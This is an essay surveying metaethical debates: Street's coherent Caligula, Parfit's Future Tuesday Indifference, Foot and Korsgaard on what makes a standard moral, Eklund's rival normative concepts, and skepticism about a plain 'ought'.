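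A third reader, who didn't eat steak, asked whether any discovery about the brains of cattle could bring people who eat steak and people who don't to agree. Someone replied that he accepted the facts about cattle and still thought eating steak was a good idea. Neither he nor anyone else has thought about it for a million years, so the evidence that human values would converge is no better than the evidence that they wouldn't. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* simply asserts that human values do not all converge to a single point on reflection.

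If human values converge about murder but not about eating meat, "wrong" could name one property when people discuss murder and several when they discuss eating meat. Yudkowsky would then be an invariantist about some moral questions and something very like a contextualist about others. A single person's values might also never become coherent, however long she thought. The word "right" might then name nothing when she used it, although she would surely still mean something by it. Chappell's complaint about infallibility wouldn't apply to her, but only because "right" would name nothing for her to be infallible about.

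### A more naive view of moral belief

In "A Defense of Naive Metaethics" (2011), Will Sawin argues that "I ought to do this" doesn't mean "I think I ought to do this", or even "I would think so if I were smarter". He thinks no definition in terms of facts about the world can replace it. We can use our beliefs about what we ought to do to make decisions without turning them into beliefs about something else.

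This fits how people experience moral doubt. A woman who wonders whether to give up meat isn't trying to predict her own opinion. If an oracle told her that after a million years of thought she would conclude that eating meat was fine, she could still ask whether that conclusion would be correct. Yudkowsky agrees that she isn't making a prediction, which was the point of the calculator example. But on his view, her question makes sense only if she might have missed a fact or argument, or been changed by something other than an argument. On Sawin's view, she can ask it even when she is certain that none of this has happened, which seems a more accurate description of moral belief.

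The naive view has a harder time explaining why we should expect any of these beliefs to be true. Subhan points out to Obert that natural selection gave human beings parental love because it helped their children survive, so if morality is independent of human nature, it is a remarkable coincidence that love turns out to be good. Obert suggests that we may have been lucky enough to evolve in harmony with morality, but soon admits that this isn't very plausible. Yudkowsky doesn't need to appeal to luck, because he thinks love is one of the things that "good" was about from the start. An expressivist doesn't need to either, and can also accept most of what Sawin says about the woman's doubt by treating her belief as a plan about what to eat rather than a description of anything.

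## A consistent Caligula and the morality of an alien agent

Unlike the Pebblesorters, who don't care about suffering, Caligula wants there to be as much of it as possible. He is an imaginary agent named after the Roman emperor, invented by Allan Gibbard and made well known by Sharon Street. He is "ideally coherent", meaning he is not wrong about any of the facts and none of his values conflict. The real Caligula presumably liked things besides cruelty and might have changed if he had thought harder about them, but the imaginary one wants above all to torture people, and no amount of reflection would change this.

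Street thinks this Caligula has most reason to torture people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) classes her as a Humean constructivist. Constructivists believe that truths about what people have reason to do depend on the standpoint of agents who are deciding what to do. Humean constructivists add that agents don't all have to value the same things, and that what an agent has reason to do follows from the facts and what that agent happens to value.

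For Street, then, a claim about reasons is relative to the agent's evaluative standpoint. This is a kind of agent relativism about reasons, not about right and wrong. On this view, everyone, including Caligula's victims, should agree that he has reason to torture them, though they also have excellent reasons to stop him.

Caligula can still make mistakes. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, describes Street's theory as allowing agents to be wrong about what is normatively true for them. Suppose a less well-informed Caligula banishes a senator because he believes exile will make the senator miserable, but the senator turns out to love living by the sea. By his own values, Caligula had no reason to banish the senator.

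Street accepts this view of Caligula partly because she thinks the alternatives fail. She also denies that her relativism is alarming. A man doesn't love his wife any less because he might never have met her, and Street thinks our moral commitments can likewise be compelling even though we might have had different ones. Michael Bratman objects that the driving force of love differs from its authority. An obsession can be compelling without giving anyone a good reason to act on it. Street could answer that an obsession lacks authority when it conflicts with the person's other values. That seems fair, but none of Caligula's other values conflict with his cruelty.

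### Pain on Tuesdays

Horror alone may lead people to deny that Caligula has reason to torture anyone. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described a man who raises the same problem without hurting anybody else. He dislikes pain as much as the rest of us, but he doesn't care about pain he will feel on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that the pain will be his. Parfit thought the man's preferences were plainly irrational.

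Street suspects that we find the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays irrational because we haven't imagined him in enough detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two versions of him. In one, his indifference ends at midnight, when Tuesday begins and he regrets having scheduled a painful operation for that day. His earlier selves plot to put the agony on Tuesday, and his Tuesday self tries to escape it. This looks more like a war between several people than one irrational person.

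In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, doesn't mind Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. His psychology changes once a week, and he becomes detached from his pain, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. So it seems quite sensible for him to schedule painful operations for Tuesdays.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded the pain. So he may only be choosing to have pain when it won't make him suffer. To find out, we could offer him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and a machine that will make him suffer intensely on Tuesday while convincing him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays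 after all. If he chooses the machine, he seems as irrational as Parfit thought.

This is a good objection to Street's attempt to make him seem sane, but her theory can survive it. She can say that a man who really doesn't value avoiding suffering on Tuesdays has most reason to choose the machine, however odd we find him. Her theory has more trouble once he is in the machine, begging for it to stop because he thinks it is Wednesday. It is actually Tuesday, and his values give him no reason to avoid pain on a Tuesday, so Street apparently has to say that he is mistaken in thinking he has a reason to want the agony to end.

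### Three meanings of "by its own lights"

Someone who says that torture is "moral by Caligula's own lights" could mean any of three things:

- that torturing people is what he most wants to do;
- that he judges that he has most reason to do it;
- that he judges it right by a standard that works as a morality for him.

Ordinary people's wants often conflict with their judgments about what they have most reason to do. A smoker may want a cigarette more than anything and still think she has most reason not to have one. Caligula is ideally coherent, so he both wants to torture people and judges that he has most reason to. But the story doesn't imply that he has a morality. He need not blame a merciful emperor, feel guilty about taking a day off from torture, or admire cruelty in anyone else. If he has no moral standard, then there is no standard of his by which torture is moral or immoral.

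We could also imagine a zealous Caligula who thinks that everyone ought to torture people, blames the merciful, and is ashamed of his own moments of kindness. He at least seems to have a morality that requires torture, but having such a morality takes much more than a consistent love of cruelty.

The difference between reasons and morality helps Street. According to a comment by a reader called Angra Mainyu on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), part of Street's reply about Caligula is to set aside our intuitions about strictly *moral* reasons, which may differ from overall reasons. She can therefore say that Caligula has most reason to torture people without saying that it is morally all right for him to do so. Harman could not say this as easily, because he tied the wrongness of an act to the agent's reasons.

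Within a community, too, an action can fit some of the three meanings and not others. Suppose some beings have a rule against looking at hedgehogs by moonlight. They blame people who break it, excuse those who glance at a hedgehog by accident, and feel guilty about looking even if nobody saw them. A zoologist among them longs to look. She also judges that she has most reason to look tonight, because she won't get another chance to finish her research. She looks, although she believes it is wrong, and feels guilty afterwards. She did what she most wanted to do and thought she had most reason to do, but her action was wrong by her own moral standard, provided that the rule about hedgehogs is a moral rule.

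### What makes a standard a moral one

In *Morality, Definition of*, Wong divides the features people attribute to morality into formal and material ones. The formal features include overriding other aims and being universalizable, meaning that the same judgment applies to everyone in relevantly similar circumstances. The material features concern content, such as benefit and harm.

R. M. Hare proposed a formal test by which a man's moral principles are the universal principles he acts on. *Is Moral a Dirty Word* recounts Philippa Foot's reply that not treading on the lines between paving stones wouldn't be a moral principle even if someone always obeyed it and expected others to do the same. Foot suggested that moral principles are serious and have a particular content, namely human good and harm.

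Formal tests also have trouble with more realistic examples. Some misers put greed above everything else, but this doesn't make greed a morality. Many people think telling a white lie is slightly wrong, yet let other considerations outweigh that moral judgment. Requiring universality excludes a miser who wants only himself to be rich, but it doesn't exclude the zealous Caligula, as long as he accepts that other people ought to torture him.

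*Moral Arguments* (Foot, 1958) makes the fullest case for a test of content. It argues against the view of Stevenson and Hare that two people could agree about all the facts and still reach opposite moral conclusions, because each decides which facts count. Foot compares moral words with "rude", which expresses disapproval but correctly applies only to behaviour that causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Suppose a man says it is rude to walk slowly up to a front door, but doesn't think this offends anybody. He has lost the concept of rudeness, rather than expressed a strange opinion about it, because he has left out the idea of offence.

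A person can refuse to talk about rudeness, but Foot thinks that once he agrees to discuss whether something is rude, he can't choose for himself what counts as evidence. She believes that moral discussion is similar, and that nobody can call something a duty without trying to show why it matters. She asks whether an extreme "moral eccentric" could think a character trait was a virtue because of the harm it did, and replies that such a man would not even be a moral eccentric.

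This more or less describes the zealous Caligula, who praises cruelty because it hurts. If Foot is right, he has no morality, rather than a horrible one, even though he blames people and feels ashamed.

The hedgehogs are also Foot's example. She finds it very hard to accept that a rule could be a moral rule if the people who obeyed it admitted it was completely pointless. If they instead believed that looking at a hedgehog by moonlight made a child fall ill, they would be mistaken about hedgehogs, but their rule would be about harm and we would easily recognize it as moral.

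Foot expects critics to accuse her of simply defining "moral" in favour of our own code. She answers that they assume the rules she excludes are moral rules, which she denies. Nobody thinks it parochial to say that a rule someone is free to invent for himself can't be a rule of etiquette. She admits that we might draw the boundaries of morality in the wrong place. If our criteria excluded Nietzsche, for example, we would have to change them. Nietzsche said he wanted to increase suffering, but he defended this by connecting it with strength and individuality, and people can argue about whether those are worth the suffering. Caligula gives no defence that people could argue about in this way.

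Foot also thought that emotions have to be about the right sort of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes her example of a person who claims to be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour, which makes no sense without some special background, such as recovery from a stroke. A defender of the hedgehog community might say that its guilt, blame and excuses are enough to make its rule a moral one. But if guilt is like pride, we can't just stipulate that its members feel guilty about hedgehogs. They may feel a sort of disgust or anxiety that we have wrongly called guilt.

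This is less convincing for guilt than for pride. People can feel guilty about breaking a promise to someone who has died, even if they think it left nobody worse off. If a community's members forgive one another, make amends and teach their children to resist temptation, it would be stubborn to deny that they have a morality, even if what tempts them is a hedgehog.

How much this matters depends on what we use the word "morality" for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes a descriptive sense from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, a morality is roughly a code that some group or person actually accepts. As the entry points out, an outsider can use the word this way without committing to anything, so we can easily grant that the hedgehog community has a morality. In the normative sense, a morality is a code that all moral agents would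 endorse under certain conditions. A pointless rule about hedgehogs is a poor candidate for that, and Foot's test is much more plausible here. It may also be wrong to assume that all moral systems share some set of features. The entry mentions that Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued against a similar assumption.

### Whether Caligula contradicts himself

In 1959 Foot argued that everyone has reason to be just. People need one another's help, so she thought the virtues were as useful to us as our limbs. The real Caligula, whose own guards killed him, illustrates quite well how injustice can harm the unjust person. But she later gave up this argument, partly because being just can harm a person far more than it benefits him. By 1972 she thought a man who rejects morality can be guilty of "villainy but not of inconsistency". She still believed everyone has reason to look after their own interests,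 whatever their desires. So she could have called Parfit's man irrational for choosing agony on Tuesday, and Caligula only wicked.

Christine Korsgaard thinks that Caligula is inconsistent as well. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. They answer by thinking about who they are, such as an artist, a citizen or a friend. These identities give them reasons only if they endorse them on reflection.
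3. The things they pursue therefore get their value from their own capacity for rational choice, which Korsgaard calls their humanity. To value anything, they must value this capacity.
4. They can't consistently value humanity in themselves without valuing it in everyone else.

Korsgaard discusses a Mafioso who fails as a rational agent because he can't justify what he does by principles that apply to everyone. On her view, Caligula makes the same mistake. His own values commit him to respecting the people he tortures, so torture would be wrong by his own standard, and an ideally coherent Caligula is a contradiction in terms.

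Critics reject the third step, arguing that what makes a thing valuable need not be valuable itself. Illness makes medicine valuable, but people who value medicine don't have to value illness. The fourth step is also doubtful, since Caligula might value his capacity for choice only because it is his own. Street thinks no moral conclusions follow just from being an agent who values things.

Korsgaard answers the critics with principles that are constitutive of agency, meaning that a being has to conform to them to be an agent at all. A house has to provide shelter, so a building that doesn't is a bad house or not a house. Similarly, she thinks an agent who acts on principles others couldn't share is failing at being an agent.

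In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) objects that Caligula may not care whether he is an agent. He could happily be a *shmagent*, a being that lacks whatever is constitutive of agency but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. Someone who moves a rook diagonally isn't playing chess, but this is a criticism only if he has a reason to play chess rather than another game with the same pieces. Korsgaard has replaced the question "Why be moral?" with "Why be an agent?", and Enoch thinks she needs to answer that too.

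Some of Korsgaard's defenders reply that nobody can opt out of agency the way people can opt out of chess. Someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, which is something agents do. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that Korsgaard doesn't need to supply such a reason, because the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. This seems right, since a man can have duties as a father without having had any reason to become one. But it only shows that agency *could* be a source of reasons. Korsgaard still has to show that agency requires Caligula to value humanity, and her third and fourth steps don't seem strong enough for that.

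Enoch's objection also applies to Street, who thinks that some norms are constitutive of valuing. For example, a person who sees no reason at all to take the steps needed to reach a goal doesn't value that goal. Someone might ask why he should be a valuer. Street can reply that any question about reasons must be asked from some evaluative standpoint. If Caligula asks from his own standpoint, his values determine the answer, and if he asks from none, his question is as ill-posed as the astronaut's question about winter. Street can say this more easily than Korsgaard can, since Street isn't trying to get Caligula to stop torturing people.

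### Whether agony is bad whatever anyone values

Parfit is a realist about reasons, so he doesn't need to find a contradiction in Caligula's values. According to Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, he holds that we can see we have a reason to avoid future agony, even if we don't care about it now, just as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2. We can also have reasons to prevent other people's suffering. On this view, Caligula and the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays are both ignoring reasons that apply to them. Parfit thinks that nothing would matter if there were no such objective truths.

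Street replies that she also believes there are truths about reasons, and that we have some idea what they are. She denies only that these truths are independent of everyone's attitudes. On her view, the agony of Caligula's victims matters a great deal to them and to anyone who cares about them. Parfit wants it to matter even if nobody cares. Most people probably want this too when they think about Caligula, which is the best reason to hope that Parfit is right.

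*A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value* (Street, 2006) contains Street's main argument against realism. Natural selection has greatly influenced what human beings value, and realists have to say how this influence is related to the independent truths they believe in. If there is no relation, they are left with the coincidence that troubled Obert in Yudkowsky's dialogue. If they say instead that our ancestors survived because they could perceive truths about value, they are offering a scientific explanation, and there is a better one. Parents who loved their children left more descendants, whether or not they had reason to love them.

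This argument somewhat weakens Parfit's comparison with arithmetic. Someone who sees two lions go into a cave and one come out had better believe one is still inside, and it is hard to explain why this belief is useful without assuming that it is true. But any animal that didn't mind pain on Tuesdays would injure itself every week and leave fewer offspring, so we would be certain that Parfit's man is irrational whether or not there were independent truths about reasons. A realist could answer that we know agony is bad from what it feels like, not from inherited instincts. This is probably the realist's best answer, though it applies more easily to one's own pain than to that of Caligula's victims.

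In *Good as Usual* (2025), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that it takes little to be a realist about value. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) agrees that it takes no more than being a realist about other high-level properties, but argues that realists have usually wanted something more, which Gibbard described as a property of "conclusive to-be-doneness". The difference matters for Caligula because he could agree that torture has the property of being bad and carry on torturing. Realism of Williamson's kind may not be enough to show that he was ignoring a reason.

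Some philosophers who share Street's debt to Hume think Caligula goes wrong in another way. James Lenman holds that people have to settle what to do by deliberating with one another, and that this rules out torturing for fun. On this view, Caligula's failure is political and need not involve any flaw in his reflections. Dale Dorsey thinks people like Caligula are socially dysfunctional and undermine our shared understanding of ourselves as socially productive beings. Both accounts are sensible for a human emperor, but they help less with an alien Caligula who has never lived in a society and needs nothing from anyone except their pain.

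Street has since looked for something that could give every agent a reason to be compassionate. In work published in 2016, she suggests that ethics could be objective if it were the best solution to a problem that all agents face, which is that we become attached to things and then lose them. Caligula has this problem too, since his victims will eventually die and so will he. Drawing on Buddhism, Street proposes solving it by identifying with a "standpoint of pure awareness", which belongs to no one in particular and has nothing to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that such an impersonal standpoint would alienate people from their own lives, and Caligula might well prefer to keep his attachments and accept losing them. Even if he took up this standpoint and became compassionate, Street's new ethics would not imply that his torture had been wrong, because it does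 not use the concepts of right, wrong and obligation.

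## Choosing between "right" and a rival concept

Foot could deny that the zealous Caligula has a morality, and Yudkowsky could say that the Pebblesorters aren't talking about what is right. Both claims are harder to make about a community whose words "good", "right" and "ought" guide decisions and blame exactly as ours do but pick out different actions. Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, built his 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts* around such a community, which he first described in *Alternative Normative Concepts* (2012).

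Eklund says that this community's words have the same normative role as ours. He writes their words with an asterisk, so they try to do what they ought* to do, just as we try to do what we ought to do. He has in mind the words people use after taking everything into account. A woman who knows that morality requires her to give away her savings can still ask whether she ought to do it, and "ought*" is a rival to the "ought" in her question.

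The two words are rivals because they share a role. In *Choosing Normative Concepts*, a review of the book, McPherson explains this with a character called Bad Guy. If Bad Guy used "ought*" only to state the rules of a horrible game he enjoys, we could criticize his choice to play it, and nobody would find this puzzling. But if he uses "ought*" to settle what to do, all things considered, we can criticize him only with our own "ought".

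Suppose our "ought" forbids killing an innocent person whatever the benefits, while another community's "ought*" requires whatever produces the most good. They are about to sacrifice an innocent child to save several other people. Sparing the child is right, but it isn't right*. We tell them that they ought not to kill the child. They agree, and reply that they ought* to. We protest that what they ought* to do isn't what they *really* ought to do. They agree again, but point out that what we ought to do isn't what anyone really ought* to do. As Eklund says, all their replies are true, yet we may still feel that they have missed something.

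They can match anything we say in our defence:

| We can say truly | They can say truly |
|---|---|
| Sparing the child is right. | Killing the child is right*. |
| In sparing the child, we do what we ought to do. | In killing the child, we do what we ought* to do. |
| People ought to do what they ought to do, even when they ought* to do something else. | People ought* to do what they ought* to do, even when they ought to do something else. |

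### The further question

Many people will still want to know whether we or the people who use "right*" have got it right. Eklund calls this the further question, because it seems to remain after we have settled which acts are right and which are right*. It is unsettling for both groups, because if they can be tragically mistaken about it while doing everything they ought* to do, so can we when we do everything we ought to do.

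Nobody seems able to ask which concept to choose, "right" or a rival, "right*". If we ask which acts are really right, the answer is the acts our word "right" applies to, because those are the right ones. This is too easy to be what we wanted to know. People who use "right*" can ask which acts are really right* and get the opposite answer just as easily. Asking which word we ought to use, or have most reason to use, is no better if "ought" and "reason" have rivals too.

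A neutral word would help, but one is hard to find. Some metaphysicians think that certain properties are more natural or fundamental than others, and Ted Sider has suggested recasting disputes about beauty as disputes about whether any aesthetic word picks out such a property. We could similarly ask whether rightness or rightness* is more fundamental. Eklund answers by imagining two communities that use "tasty" for different things, where everything the first community likes contains one particular chemical. The first community's word picks out the more natural property, but this doesn't mean that its members have better taste.

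*Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2026) presents the difficulty as a dilemma. Suppose we say that one of the two concepts is "privileged". If "privileged" means something like "the one we ought to use", the other community can say that its own concept is privileged*. If it means having some descriptive feature, we have changed the subject, since a person deciding whether to kill a child isn't wondering which concept has that feature. An opponent could also propose a different feature, and we would have to explain why ours was the one that mattered.

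None of this contradicts moral realism as philosophers usually define it. It could be a fact, whatever anyone thinks, both that killing the child isn't right and that it is right*. Eklund's target is someone he calls the ardent realist, who believes that reality itself favours certain ways of valuing and acting. If the facts about what people ought* to do are just as objective as the facts about what we ought to do, reality doesn't seem to favour our way of acting over theirs. The ardent realist would then seem to need more than objective facts about what we ought to do, though she might have thought those were enough.

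McPherson complains that Eklund never says which philosophers are ardent realists and that he describes their view only in metaphors. McPherson also suspects that people who reject ardent realism will find the symmetry alarming. *Against SCHMOUGHT* gives an example that suggests he is right. A woman receives a Christmas bonus she doesn't need and concludes that she ought to give it away. Then she thinks of a slightly less demanding standard, which determines what she "ought-lite" to do. It forbids killing people and polluting rivers, and it requires people richer than she is to give to charity, but it lets her keep the bonus and buy a television. She had always thought it very important to do what she ought. Now she can't see why it should matter more than doing what she ought-lite, and she can be confused about this without having any view about what reality favors.

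### Whether there could be such a community

Several theories of how words get their reference imply that Eklund's community is possible. On Boyd's causal theory, different properties could regulate two words that play the same role in people's lives. Boyd considers the objection that in the sixteenth century, when people believed in the divine right of kings, talk about rights tracked the well-being of kings and aristocrats. He replies that human well-being in general regulated such talk even then. Eklund thinks that this may be a reasonable guess about the sixteenth century, but that it doesn't rule out a possible community that uses such words differently.

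Horgan and Timmons had used Moral Twin Earth to attack theories like Boyd's, but they relied on the intuition that the two peoples mean the same thing by "right". Eklund doesn't need this intuition, because if it is correct, Boyd's theory is false, and if it isn't, Boyd still has to address the further question.

An ardent realist will probably want to hold that any two words with the same normative role must refer to the same property. Eklund's scenario would then be impossible. The people who kill the child would be using a word that means what "right" means, and either they or we would be mistaken about which acts are right. Schroeter and Schroeter (2021), in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, see why philosophers find this view attractive, since it would allow human beings and intelligent spiders to disagree directly about what is right, however different their moral views.

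They reject it because a word's normative role, which is its connections with motives, emotions and action, contains too little information. A realist needs these connections to single out one property from all the possible ones, including properties that differ from it only in remote possible worlds. This is a serious objection. People can act on a word and blame those who don't, whether the word refers to producing the most happiness or to producing the most happiness without killing anyone, and it is hard to see how the acting and blaming could determine which one the word refers to.

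Describing the role of "right" in more detail might decide between it and a rival concept. Hare thought that moral judgments prescribe actions, apply universally and override other judgments, and he tried to derive a version of consequentialism from these features alone. But Eklund points out that the more specific a role is, the easier it is to imagine a community whose words have a slightly different one. Even if Hare's derivation worked, we could still ask why we should make moral judgments instead of "moral*" judgments with other features, a problem Eklund calls an embarrassment of riches.

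A lack of rivals to our concepts probably wouldn't be enough to satisfy an ardent realist, either. In *Reply to Critics*, Eklund imagines a capricious god who decides that all words with the role of "right" will apply to the same actions. There would then be no rival to "right", but the god's whim wouldn't make those actions worth choosing. Similarly, if only one person has ever sung a certain song, hers is the best performance so far, even if she sang badly. Eklund replies that ardent realism requires ruling out rivals, even if that isn't enough, and that if nothing is enough, that counts against ardent realism.

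### Two arguments that the rivals are not rivals

*Against SCHMOUGHT* argues that we should refuse to believe in rival concepts, without first finding a theory of how "ought" gets its reference. The argument concerns someone who understands both words:

1. If she judges that you ought to adopt a puppy, she commits herself to approving of your adopting it. If she denies that you ought to, she commits herself to not approving.
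2. "Ought*" has the same role, so judgments about what you ought* to do bring the same commitments.
3. If she judges that you ought to adopt the puppy but denies that you ought* to, she therefore commits herself both to approving and to not approving.
4. This is irrational, so she can't rationally think that the two words apply to different actions.

A volunteer might be asked to check every action on a list that he approves of, and also to circle every action that he approves of. If he checks an action but doesn't circle it, he has either made a slip or become confused about what he is doing.

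One could reply that the other community may also have a rival to "irrational". *Against SCHMOUGHT* answers that a person who already cares about being rational can reject this concept too, since nobody has given her a reason to adopt it. That seems fair. Step 2 is weaker, because we can know what a word applies to without using it. An ethnographer can find out that the other community's sentence "Killing the child is right*" is true in their language without approving of anything. *Against SCHMOUGHT* denies that a statement about what the word applies to can be neutral in this way. But if it can, the argument shows only that one person shouldn't act on both words at once, and leaves open the further question of which to act on.

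In a master's thesis at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, *Understanding the Alternative Normative Concepts*, Spiller (2026) argues that Eklund's problem rests on an unstated assumption about what makes one normative concept different from another, which he calls the Fragility Assumption. Some current views of normative concepts reject it. On those views, Spiller argues, the supposed alternatives to our concepts aren't alternatives, and the realist has a simple answer to Eklund. Spiller claims only that nobody is obliged to accept the assumption, so Eklund needs to argue for it.

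If Hare translated his islanders' word correctly, they have our concept of good and apply it to different people, so they don't have a rival concept. But a realist needs more than a shared concept, because for a contextualist two speakers can share the concept of wrongness and still refer to different properties. We could then restate Eklund's problem as the question of which property to be guided by. So Spiller's realist must also hold that the two communities' words refer to the same property, and the Schroeters' objection applies to at least one way of defending that claim.

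### If nobody can state the question

Someone who accepts that rival concepts are possible could say that the further question is real and important even though no language can express it. Eklund mentions this option mainly for completeness and calls it "rather desperate". If nobody can express the question, presumably nobody can think it either, and it is unclear what an ardent realist believes when she believes it has an answer. Even if the question exists, its answer might not be objective.

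Alternatively, there may be no further question about which concept to follow. Some acts are right, some are right*, and a person who has to choose between them simply picks one. Eklund says in 2026 that something like this may be his own view. This view leaves open how much we should still care about what is right. In his 2012 paper, he distinguishes a complacent attitude, on which we care as much as before, from a deflationary one, on which we conclude that questions about right and wrong matter less than we thought. He finds the deflationary attitude clearly more reasonable. We can reassure ourselves that it is good to do what we ought to do, but the other community can reassure itself in the same way that it is good* to do what it ought* to do.

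This criticism of complacency seems too harsh. Yudkowsky was complacent in this sense about the Pebblesorters, who are p-better than us, and he had a decent reason to be. People who refuse to kill the child usually refuse because the child would die, not because they think their standard is objectively correct. The child's death is no less of a reason when they discover that another community uses a different word. But they can no longer believe that the other community has overlooked something, since its members can likewise point to the people they saved. This will disappoint anyone who needed that belief in order to care about right and wrong.

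In *How to choose normative concepts*, Lau (2022) sees no decisive argument against ardent realism but thinks it "may die a death by a thousand cuts". He considers whether a realist could say what it is for a concept to be privileged, just as chemists say what it is to be water. "Water is H₂O" is informative, isn't circular and doesn't change the subject. But chemists could show that water and H₂O have the same physical properties, and nobody has a comparable way to investigate privilege. Lau suggests that a realist could accept that our concepts are privileged without trying to explain why, or could adopt a less ardent view on which what is normative depends on a perspective, much as reasons do for Street.

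### Expressivism and the question of what to do

Expressivists seem able to avoid the problem. They could translate the other community's word as "ought", as Hare translated the islanders' word as "good", and say that the community approves of killing the child while we don't. We would then be disagreeing with the community, and the two verdicts would not both be true.

Eklund argues that this doesn't give anyone what the ardent realist wanted. He considers several ways expressivism might help. Gibbard writes about the "last ought before action", the one a person uses when she has all the facts and only has to decide. Perhaps everyone who deliberates must have a concept with this role, but it doesn't follow that all such concepts apply to the same acts. An expressivist who is also a deflationist about truth can add that she will call "You ought to do it" true exactly when she calls "You ought*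 to do it" true, because she expresses her approval with both. Eklund replies that this shows only that she approves in the same way whichever word she uses.

Golub's *Quasi-naturalism and the Problem of Alternative Normative Concepts* is the most developed expressivist attempt to answer Eklund. Golub argues that the other community's concepts either compete with ours or don't. If they don't, we can ignore them. If they do, we can settle who is right by ordinary moral argument, arguing that our claims about what people ought to do are true and theirs are false. Eklund asks what would make theirs false. If the answer is that the world is a certain way, or that the role of "ought" fixes what it applies to, realists could say the same without expressivism. If the answer is only that we express disapproval when we call their claims false, the other community can express disapproval of our claims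 in the same way. Eklund concludes that any solution available to expressivists is equally available to others.

This is convincing within its limits, but many expressivists never wanted reality to favour anything. Eklund discusses a more modest use of expressivism that suits them, and it seems to me the most natural reaction to his scenario.

On this view, statements about what people ought to do and what they ought* to do are factual, but the question of what to do is not. A person answers it by deciding. That would explain why something seems to remain open once we know which acts are right and which are right*, and why no further fact could settle it. Clarke-Doane (2026) holds a view of this kind in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, on which knowing what we ought to do, understood as knowing a fact, doesn't settle what to do. Eklund wonders whether "what to do" might have a rival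 too. This is hard to make sense of if the question is just a decision, because a person who has decided to spare the child has no other decision left to make.

### Whether there is a plain "ought"

A similar problem can arise within a single community. At a family dinner, a relative makes a derogatory remark without meaning any harm. A guest morally ought to say something, but speaking up would be awkward for her and would spoil an evening that matters a great deal to the host, so self-interest and good manners both favour silence. She may know all this and still wonder what she ought to do, with no "morally" or "prudentially" attached. Philosophers call this what she ought to do *simpliciter*.

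Copp (1997), in *The Ring of Gyges*, argues that when morality and self-interest conflict, there is no such fact. Gyges, in Plato's *Republic*, has a ring that makes him invisible, and he can use it to kill the king and take the throne. Suppose he would have a splendid life as king. Then he prudentially ought to kill the king and morally ought not to. To say which he ought to do simpliciter, we need a standard that is more important than all the others. Call it S. Copp thinks that a standard can be more important only as judged by some standard, which we can call R, and that this leads to trouble either way:

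- If R is S itself, then S is supreme only by its own criteria. This is no distinction, because morally Gyges ought to follow morality and prudentially he ought to follow self-interest.
- If R is a different standard, its verdict settles the matter only if R is more important than S. But then S wasn't the most important standard.

Saying that R and S are equally important doesn't help, because a third standard would have to rank them as equal, and we could ask how important that standard is too. Copp allows that if every standard favours the same option, that option is best, period. His argument therefore leaves many ordinary decisions unaffected.

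Baker (2018), in *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, agrees with Copp's conclusion but finds a gap in the argument. S might be supreme without any standard making it so, just as many realists think that some facts about reasons have no further explanation. Baker's own argument starts from Gyges's problem, which is that he has too many oughts. Adding another is an odd way to solve it. Even if Gyges ought simpliciter to kill the king, he still morally ought not to. The new "ought" helps only if it is special, and philosophers usually explain how by saying that it has authority or force, or that it trumps the others.

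Baker thinks these are metaphors and that attempts to replace them fail. If they mean that Gyges *ought* to follow the plain "ought", we need to know which "ought" this is. Prudentially, he ought to follow self-interest. If it is the plain "ought" again, the explanation is circular. If they mean that a judgment about the plain "ought" will determine what Gyges does, a strong enough desire would also determine that. Calling it the "ought" that takes everything into account is not enough either, because two standards could take the same things into account and weigh them differently. According to Baker, the only coherent notion of a plain "ought" has preposterous implications about what people ought to do.

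Even without a plain "ought", people still have to choose. Evan Tiffany compares commitment to morality with supporting the Vancouver Canucks over the Toronto Maple Leafs. A fan can support his team wholeheartedly without believing that any deep truth makes it the right one. Case (2016), in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, objects that on this view any coherent standard can supply reasons, including standards of rudeness and anarchy. Every option then has unlimited reasons for and against it, which leaves us no better off than if there were no reasons at all. Case compares this to a title of distinction, which means nothing if everyone has it. In Case's example, Burmese independence activists called one another "Thakin", or "master", the title their British rulers demanded.

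Tiffany could say that only the standards a person supports give him reasons, but Case replies that reasons would then depend entirely on his attitudes, and there would really be just one standard. Copp avoids the problem by holding, roughly, that a moral standard has authority if a society needs its members to share it in order to flourish. A standard that ranks actions by how much love for the moon they express therefore doesn't count. Case doubts that anyone can draw this line without relying on a view about what we ought to do simpliciter. This is a fair challenge, though Copp could answer that what a society needs is a separate question from whether a standard is supreme.

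### A defence of the plain "ought"

Brown (2023), in *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter*, asks why Gyges faces a conflict. He prudentially ought to kill the king and morally ought not to, and both claims can be true because they concern different standards. The two judgments conflict only if each commits him to acting on it, since he can't both kill the king and spare him. Brown denies that they do, holding that only a judgment about what a person ought to do simpliciter commits that person to act. Gyges can therefore recognize that killing the king would best serve his interests and, without inconsistency, not do it.

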